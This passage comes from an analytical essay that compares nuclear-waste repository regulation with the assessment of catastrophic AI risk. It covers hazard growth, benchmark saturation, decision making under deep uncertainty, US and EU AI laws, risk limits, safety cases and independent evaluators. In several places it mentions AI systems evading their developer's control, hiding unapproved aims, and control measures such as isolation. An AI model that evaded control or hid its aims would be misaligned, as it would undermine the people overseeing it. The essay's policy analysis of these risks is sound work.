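| Halves | 0.000002 | 0.2% |
| Stays the same | 0.001 | 1% |
| Grows by half | 0.04 | 11% |
| Doubles | 0.5 | 64% |

The doubling is an assumption, and no data show that the risk of an AI catastrophe is growing at that rate. The risk could grow as companies use more agents and give them more access, or fall if safeguards improve faster than the models do. We can't tell from rising benchmark scores which effect is stronger.

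A few years without a catastrophe would also not be enough to tell whether the hazard is growing. The chance of avoiding one for the first five years is 99.5% if the hazard stays the same and 97% if it doubles every year.

Uncertainty about growth also rules out one of DOE's shortcuts. DOE could replace an uncertain earthquake frequency with its average and get about the same mean dose. Suppose analysts think the AI hazard is equally likely to halve every year, stay constant or double every year for ten years. The average of the three ten-year probabilities is 22%. If they average the three growth factors first and then calculate one probability, they get only 2%, because growth compounds.

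### How repository programmes treat the distant future

Some parts of a repository system become unpredictable much sooner than others. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency estimates that the broad characteristics of a well-chosen host rock are reasonably predictable for 100,000 to a million years. Groundwater is less predictable because the climate affects it. People's diets and habits, which determine how much radioactive material they would take in, can change within a few years.

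Regulators in several countries therefore ask for different kinds of evidence about different periods. The Finnish rules of 2001 divided the future into three.

| Period | What the developer had to provide |
|---|---|
| The first several thousand years | Cautious estimates of the dose to people |
| After about 10,000 years, when ice ages may transform the surface | Estimates of how much of each radioactive substance reaches the surface, which must stay below set limits |
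| After about 200,000 years | Arguments for safety that could be mainly qualitative |

In the second period, the developer only had to estimate what would come out of the rock, which is easier to predict than how people would live on the surface. The regulator had already made assumptions about people and their surroundings when it set the release limits. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency stresses that the change of measure did not reduce protection for later generations, since the underlying limit on risk stayed the same.

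Swedish regulators required a detailed quantitative assessment for the first 1,000 years and illustrative scenarios after that. For later periods, they gave progressively less weight to calculated doses and more to whether the developer had used the best available techniques.

Engineers sometimes don't need to predict a difficult period in detail. Soon after a repository closes, heat from the waste, returning groundwater and chemical reactions affect one another in complicated ways. If the canisters stay intact until conditions settle, analysts don't need to know exactly how these processes interacted. An AI company could similarly restrict a new model's access for the first few months, while staff learn how it behaves.

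### One, five and thirty years of AI

AI analysts could also change their methods as they look further ahead. The following division is an illustration, not a published proposal.

| Period | What analysts could estimate | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Probabilities of harm from particular systems and uses, with ranges | Test results, incident reports and the number of agents with sensitive access |
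| Five years | Separate results for slow and rapid progress | Whether safeguards would work against much more capable systems, and how fast companies and governments can respond |
| Thirty years | Consequences in a few stylised scenarios, without a total probability | Whether people could still notice a serious problem, stop the systems involved and manage without them |

The thirty-year questions resemble the Finnish release limits, because analysts don't have to predict every use of a system to study whether it can be stopped. But institutions are much less stable than rock, so a company that can shut down its agents today might depend on them too heavily to do so in 2056.

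Repository regulators can also accept weaker evidence about later periods, when uncertainty is greater, because radioactive waste becomes less dangerous as it decays. After about 100,000 years, a tonne of Swedish spent fuel is about as toxic as the natural uranium used to make it. This reason does not apply to AI, because the possible harm could grow along with the uncertainty. In the example where the hazard doubles every year, half of the expected catastrophes over the ten years fall in the last year. Treating the later years less rigorously would therefore weaken the assessment of the years with the most risk.

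AI analysts have the advantage that they can keep revising their work and people can act on it, whereas a nuclear waste repository has to work unattended after closure. A company that runs a model for customers on its own computers can withdraw it next year, so it may not need to estimate the probability of catastrophe over thirty years before releasing it. It needs a longer view for choices that are hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies.

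### Keeping an assessment up to date

Reactor operators already revise their risk models as a plant changes. The IAEA's *Living Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1999) describes a model that the operator updates whenever necessary, with records linking each part to plant documents or a stated assumption. Many plants also have a "risk monitor", a program that recalculates the risk when equipment is out of service.

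Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each with an independent 1% chance of failing when needed, so the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If workers remove one for repair, the chance of having no working pump rises to 1%. The operator can calculate this within minutes because the reactor's risk model already includes both pumps. But a new AI system may create a route to harm that the old model doesn't include, and changing the model's inputs wouldn't add it.

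Jackson and colleagues describe most current AI risk models as snapshots that show one likely attack against fixed defences. Analysts could include changes over time in the model, but they would need many more uncertain inputs. It is simpler to replace the snapshots often.

At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants generally agreed that analysts should revise a model when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed timetable. Triggers could include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or a test result that contradicts an assumption. To notice these, analysts would keep a record of the assumptions behind each input, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. Some participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

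Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues proposed a similar approach to safety cases in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They link claims to measurable indicators, so that a change in an indicator alerts the developer to the claims it needs to review. This could stop a developer from accidentally relying on an old argument. But the developer still has to choose the right indicators, and a false claim with no indicator could go unnoticed.

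Delays limit what updating can achieve. Suppose again that the hazard doubles every year. If an assessment takes six months, the hazard will be about 41% higher than the estimate by the time the assessment is finished. If the developer then needs 18 months to install a new safeguard, the hazard will have quadrupled since the assessment began. To stay below a limit, the developer would have to start installing the safeguard when the estimate was a quarter of that limit. DOE has submitted a new application for WIPP every five years since 2004. A hazard that doubled every year would grow 32-fold between applications.

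Updating can also become harder as people use AI for more things. Analysts need a baseline of attacks carried out without AI to estimate uplift. Jackson and colleagues expect evidence about such attacks to become scarce as people use AI in ways that investigators cannot easily see. Analysts might then have to rely on experiments in which some participants work without AI.

### Benchmarks that stop being informative

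Murray and colleagues linked benchmark scores to the inputs of their risk model partly to make later updates simpler. The link helps only while the benchmark can distinguish between leading models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close to tell apart and near the highest level that seemed achievable.

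They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, and S is the saturation index, which runs from 0 to 1. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate SE as if each benchmark had the square root of its actual number of tasks.

The number of tasks used in the calculation has a large effect on the index. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks and the two scores are 95% and 93%. The index is 0.93 if the benchmark is treated as having 20 tasks, but 0.24 if all 400 are used, which moves it from "very high" to "low" in Akhtar and colleagues' classification. When they checked this using the full number of tasks, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking was similar. The estimate that nearly half of the benchmarks are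 saturated is therefore less secure than the finding that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated.

Keeping the test questions private made little difference to saturation, but expert-curated benchmarks were less prone to it. Saturation can also be useful to an analyst, because it may show that AI has mastered a task. But the analyst can no longer use the benchmark to learn whether the next model is slightly or vastly more capable.

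AI agents can still improve on the Remote Labor Index, but perhaps not for long. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's odds of completing a project rose about 27-fold, from 1 to 39 (a score of 2.5%) to about 7 to 10 (about 41%). If the odds grew by the same factor over the next 13 months, the score would reach 95% in December 2027. This extrapolates from only two points, so the real score could be very different.

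Analysts can link scores on an old benchmark to scores on a harder new one by testing the same models on both before the old one saturates. Experts still have to judge what success on the harder tasks would mean for an attack.

They can also use measures that detect partial progress. Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to compare pairs of agents' work, and saw steady improvement even when nearly every agent failed nearly every project. A risk model based only on the success rate would not have reflected this improvement. These comparisons have no fixed maximum score, but they show only which agent is better, not how much harm either could do.

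### Choosing without agreed probabilities

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation studied how to choose policies under "deep uncertainty", which exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. They looked for policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures, rather than the best policy for a single probability distribution.

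Lempert and others developed this into a method called robust decision making:

1. Analysts and decision-makers agree on the goals, the possible policies and the main uncertainties.
2. A computer model calculates how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which a promising policy fails.
4. They change the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.

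Lempert and David Groves used the method to study a southern California water agency's plan. They found that the plan was most vulnerable if rainfall declined, less water soaked into the ground and climate change reduced imported supplies more than expected. The agency could prepare for that combination and watch for signs of it without first agreeing on how likely it was.

One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the best available policy would have in the same future. The example below uses invented losses that combine harm from AI with the benefits people miss by not using it.

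| Policy for a new AI model | Cost if it is fairly safe | Cost if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release it to everyone at once | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Release it in stages | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Withhold it | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the model is dangerous, for example, releasing it at once leads to a loss of 100 and withholding it leads to a loss of 30, so the regret from releasing it at once is 70. Releasing it in stages has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best choice in either future.

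The policy also has the lowest expected loss if the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 8% and 71%. Two people who put the chance at 10% and 60% could therefore agree on the policy. Someone who put it at 1% would still prefer to release the model at once, so the method reduces the effect of disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

Experts' estimates of AI risk differ so widely that an average may reflect who took part more than what they know. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining several risk models, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models with better records. But models of AI catastrophe have no comparable record, so the weights would also be a matter of judgement. They also point out that two models can disagree greatly about the annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. That agreement may be enough for a company deciding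 which safeguard to build first.

An objection to minimizing maximum regret is that analysts still have to choose which futures to include, and one extreme future can change the answer. Suppose the table had a third column for a model so dangerous that releasing it in stages would cost 1,000, releasing it at once would cost more, and withholding it would still cost 30. Withholding would then have the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely that future was. But withholding a fairly safe model costs 25 more than releasing it in stages. If the only possibilities were a fairly safe model and an extremely dangerous one, withholding would have the lower expected cost if the chance of extreme danger was above about 2.5%. People who put that chance at 0.1% would therefore still disagree with people who put it at 10% about whether to withhold the model.

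The method also needs a model of what each policy would do in each future. Water engineers can calculate how much a reservoir will supply in a dry decade, but AI analysts have no comparable model of how a company's safeguards would affect a loss of control. Running a poor model through thousands of futures doesn't correct its errors. A regulator whose rules set a maximum probability of catastrophe also could not use a ranking of policies to check compliance.

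Probability estimates are probably more useful for the coming year, when analysts can compare many of them with incidents and test results. The case for robust decision making is stronger over five or thirty years, especially if analysts report how likely a future would have to be to change the decision. This method often favours policies that people can tighten or relax as they learn more, but these only work if people have time to react. London's long-term flood plan links decisions about its defences to indicators such as sea level, which rises slowly enough for engineers to build new barriers. An AI company might have only a few months between a warning sign and the release of a much more capable model.

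## What standard would the result be judged against, and by whom?

Even with a good estimate of a risk, someone has to decide whether the risk is low enough. For Yucca Mountain, the US Congress gave that decision to one agency and the job of reviewing the applicant's calculations to another. AI companies still make most such decisions about their own models.

### Sixteen years to set a limit

Under a 1992 law, the National Academy of Sciences would advise on a reasonable standard for the Yucca Mountain repository, EPA would set it, and the NRC would write it into its licensing rules. DOE then had to convince the NRC that the repository complied.

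The Academy reported in 1995 that analysts could assess the site for about a million years and that there was "no scientific basis" for stopping at 10,000. EPA's 2001 standard still stopped at 10,000 years because, EPA (2008) explains, the agency had considered later projections too uncertain for a pass-or-fail test. DOE had to calculate doses up to their peak, but only for its environmental impact statement, where no dose limit applied.

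Nevada and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued. In July 2004, a federal appeals court threw out the 10,000-year period. The judges ruled that EPA had broken the 1992 law, which required a standard "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings. They suggested that the case might have gone differently if EPA had started from the Academy's advice and then given policy reasons for adjusting it. They did not consider whether 15 millirem was a safe limit.

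In 2005, EPA proposed a second limit of 350 millirem for the period from 10,000 to a million years. It based this figure on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley, near the site, and Colorado. People near the repository would then receive no more radiation in total than Coloradans already do. Most commenters opposed the limit, arguing that it was much higher than any previous standard and unfair to future generations. In its final 2008 rule, EPA lowered the limit to 100 millirem and no longer based it on natural radiation.

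The NRC had to adopt the limit EPA chose, although more than 3,000 people sent it nearly identical objections. But it could set some of the inputs to DOE's calculation. The NRC's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) specifies how much water DOE should assume would seep deep into the mountain after the first 10,000 years. The NRC first proposed a range of 13 to 64 millimetres a year, then widened it to 10 to 100 after public comments, which raised the mean from 32 to 37.

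The final limit came 16 years after the 1992 law. In October 2014 the NRC's staff found that the design would meet the long-term safety requirements, but DOE had already abandoned the project for political reasons, without calling the site unsafe. Regulators can use a standard to judge a design, but meeting the standard doesn't oblige anyone to build the repository.

### What the law asks of AI developers

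No AI law in the European Union or the United States sets a comparable limit on catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those who sign it agree to model how these risks could lead to harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm.

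The Code calls for "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them, and experts do not agree on what they are. A developer can express its estimate as a probability or as a label such as "moderate", and it chooses its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and under its original timetable the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

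Three American states have passed similar laws. The first, California's SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires leading developers to publish their safety frameworks, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) describes it as a milder version of a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

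New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by then, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed a third law on 6 July 2026. It starts to apply in 2027.

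California and New York define catastrophic risk in the same way (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025; New York State Senate bill text). It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

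This definition specifies how bad the outcome must be but not how likely. One developer could take "material" to mean a chance of one in 100, while another could take it to mean one in a million. Because the definition requires a single incident, it also excludes gradual harm, such as hospitals becoming unable to work without AI.

The following table compares New York's law with the rules for Yucca Mountain.

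| | Yucca Mountain | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | EPA | The developer |
| What must the developer show? | That the mean dose stays below the limit for a million years | That it has assessed catastrophic risks and followed its own framework |
| When does it submit or publish the assessment? | Before construction | Before or at the same time as it releases the model |
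| Does it need approval of the assessment? | Yes, from the NRC | No |

Under New York's AI law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $3 million penalty is less than 0.6% of its revenue. A company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to write a vague one that is hard to break. The law requires detail and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets the company define its own thresholds.

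Outsiders will also see less than they could at Yucca Mountain, where critics had access to DOE's licence application. In New York, developers will send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Developers must publish summaries of their assessments of released models, but they can remove trade secrets and security information. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed model of a biological attack could help an attacker, but it means fewer people can check the work.

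AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Yucca Mountain limit took 16 years to settle, which supports this argument. But regulators don't have to rewrite a limit on harm every time the technology changes. EPA limited the dose without specifying a container design, so DOE could improve its containers without a new standard.

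### Should regulators set a numerical limit?

In other dangerous industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they stay within that limit. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan found this pattern in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They give these figures for nuclear reactors:

| Country | Damage to the reactor core | Large release of radioactive material |
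|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | 1 in 1 million per reactor per year |
| France | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | Not given |

The NRC uses its figures as goals to guide decisions, not as requirements for each reactor. British regulators rely less on such numbers and require operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

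Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered similar limits for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). For example, a limit might state how much an AI system may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. They thought such limits were more principled than limits on what a model can do, but harder to check reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability limits, and base most decisions on the capability limits. They also thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

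A regulator would have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. Suppose each new model is allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten companies each release four models a year, the total risk could reach about 0.4% a year, or 4% over a decade. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this problem, but someone would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

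Critics can object that a precise limit is meaningless when estimates differ so widely for AI. The estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study differed by a factor of about 170, so a model could pass or fail depending on whom a company asked. Using a word like "material" instead of a number would hide this disagreement without removing it. A regulator could use broad bands instead of exact figures and specify how to combine the experts' answers, as EPA did when it told DOE to use the mean dose.

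Companies could also manipulate the inputs. If a company calculates risk by multiplying five quantities and reduces each by 20%, the result falls by 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even though a reviewer might find each change reasonable. At Yucca Mountain, regulators limited this problem by setting some of the inputs themselves, including the seepage range and the factors for converting radioactive intake into a dose. An AI regulator could specify how many attackers to assume, or have an independent panel estimate the success rates.

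The hardest objection is about values. Many of the people who would bear the risk of an AI catastrophe have no say in an American or European regulator's decision, and they may disagree about how much risk the benefits justify. But a company that releases a model has already decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator's limit would at least come from a process in which the public could object, as people did to the 350-millirem proposal.

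Some people would prefer to forbid certain risks altogether, as treaties do with chemical and biological weapons. Even a ban needs some test of probability or capability, because almost any advanced model has some remote chance of contributing to a disaster. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, which left the companies to set that level themselves.

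### Safety cases for AI

A company could also argue that a system is safe without calculating its total risk. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI and described four main arguments a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would prevent it from causing one, it would behave well even though it could cause one, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies.

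*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases have taken their name from older industries without enough of the method. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of use, whereas AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to release a finished model. The paper gives the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not just because they did not crash during tests.

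For AI, a fuller safety case would explain how the developer reduced a hazard during training, for example by removing dangerous biological information from the data. It would then explain what risk remained, how safeguards reduced it further and who accepted the rest. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published example that goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The example needs an argument connecting the two, since a system can fail a test and still have the ability being tested.

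The criticism fits the history of repositories, where developers revise the safety case from site selection to final closure. But evidence from development may be less informative for AI, because developers often cannot predict how a change in training will affect a model, whereas an engineer can calculate how much a thicker wall will strengthen a container.

Feakins and colleagues' example safety case also shows why a safety case needs a list of hazards. Its main claim is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, but it examines only two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that hides aims its developer would not approve of. A reader would need some reason to believe that no other hazard matters.

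To decide when a developer has done enough, Feakins and colleagues recommend the British principle of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable". They think it helps with extinction, which could seem infinitely bad, making any risk of it unacceptable. But the principle still requires comparing costs and benefits. If a safeguard reduced the chance of killing eight billion people by one in a million, it would save 8,000 lives on average. At an illustrative $10 million per life, it would be worth $80 billion. That value depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well, so the principle does not avoid the problems of a numerical limit.

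### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Touzet and colleagues recommend combining two kinds of requirement. For unacceptable outcomes, a developer would have to guarantee that the system stays safe under specified severe conditions, and could not argue instead that those conditions are unlikely. For other risks, the developer would estimate probabilities and a regulator would compare them with a limit.

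Reactor operators already do both. For instance, they have to show that emergency cooling would protect the core if a major pipe broke and the most important safety component failed at the same time. The design either passes or fails, however rare the accident is. They also use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the risk from other combinations of failures. Aircraft manufacturers similarly have to show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment during take-off.

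The US Navy is stricter about evidence. After losing a submarine in 1963, it set up a programme called SUBSAFE to make sure that hulls stay watertight and submarines can recover from flooding. The Navy doesn't accept probabilistic assessments when it certifies a submarine, because nobody can verify them. It requires evidence from observations, measurements or tests that others can check. Nobody can verify estimates of AI catastrophe either, but submarine engineers know much better than AI developers what they need to test.

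Touzet and colleagues accept that current AI models are too opaque for strong guarantees and call for research into provably safe AI systems. Feakins and colleagues doubt that mathematical proofs can work for general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical such proofs are even for simpler software.

Developers may be able to offer firmer guarantees about the equipment around a model than about the model itself. An engineer can check that a computer has no network connection without understanding how the AI on it reasons. Isolating the computer could rule out one route to a loss of control, as long as nobody reconnects it or carries out harmful instructions for the AI. Isolation would be little help for a model that millions of customers use over the internet, or one whose weights are public.

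### Who checks the work?

In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues suggest, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. This is close to the division of work at Yucca Mountain. Current AI laws require much less. New York, for example, requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far those assessors were involved in assessing each new model.

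Illinois goes further by requiring an independent audit of developers' safety practices every year, according to *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026). Such audits could catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but they would be less useful if those procedures allow too much risk even when followed.

Some companies have voluntarily given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

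In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using four organisations makes it more likely that one will notice what another has missed. But METR works with both companies, so a flaw in its methods could affect both sets of evaluations.

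Evaluators inside a company may discover a problem long before a regulator would see it in a finished application, but unlike the NRC, they have no legal power to stop the company from going ahead. They also have far less time. Finland's regulator and its outside experts spent more than 250 person-years on the Onkalo repository. AI evaluators may have only a few months before the next model, and no official limit against which to judge the risk they find.
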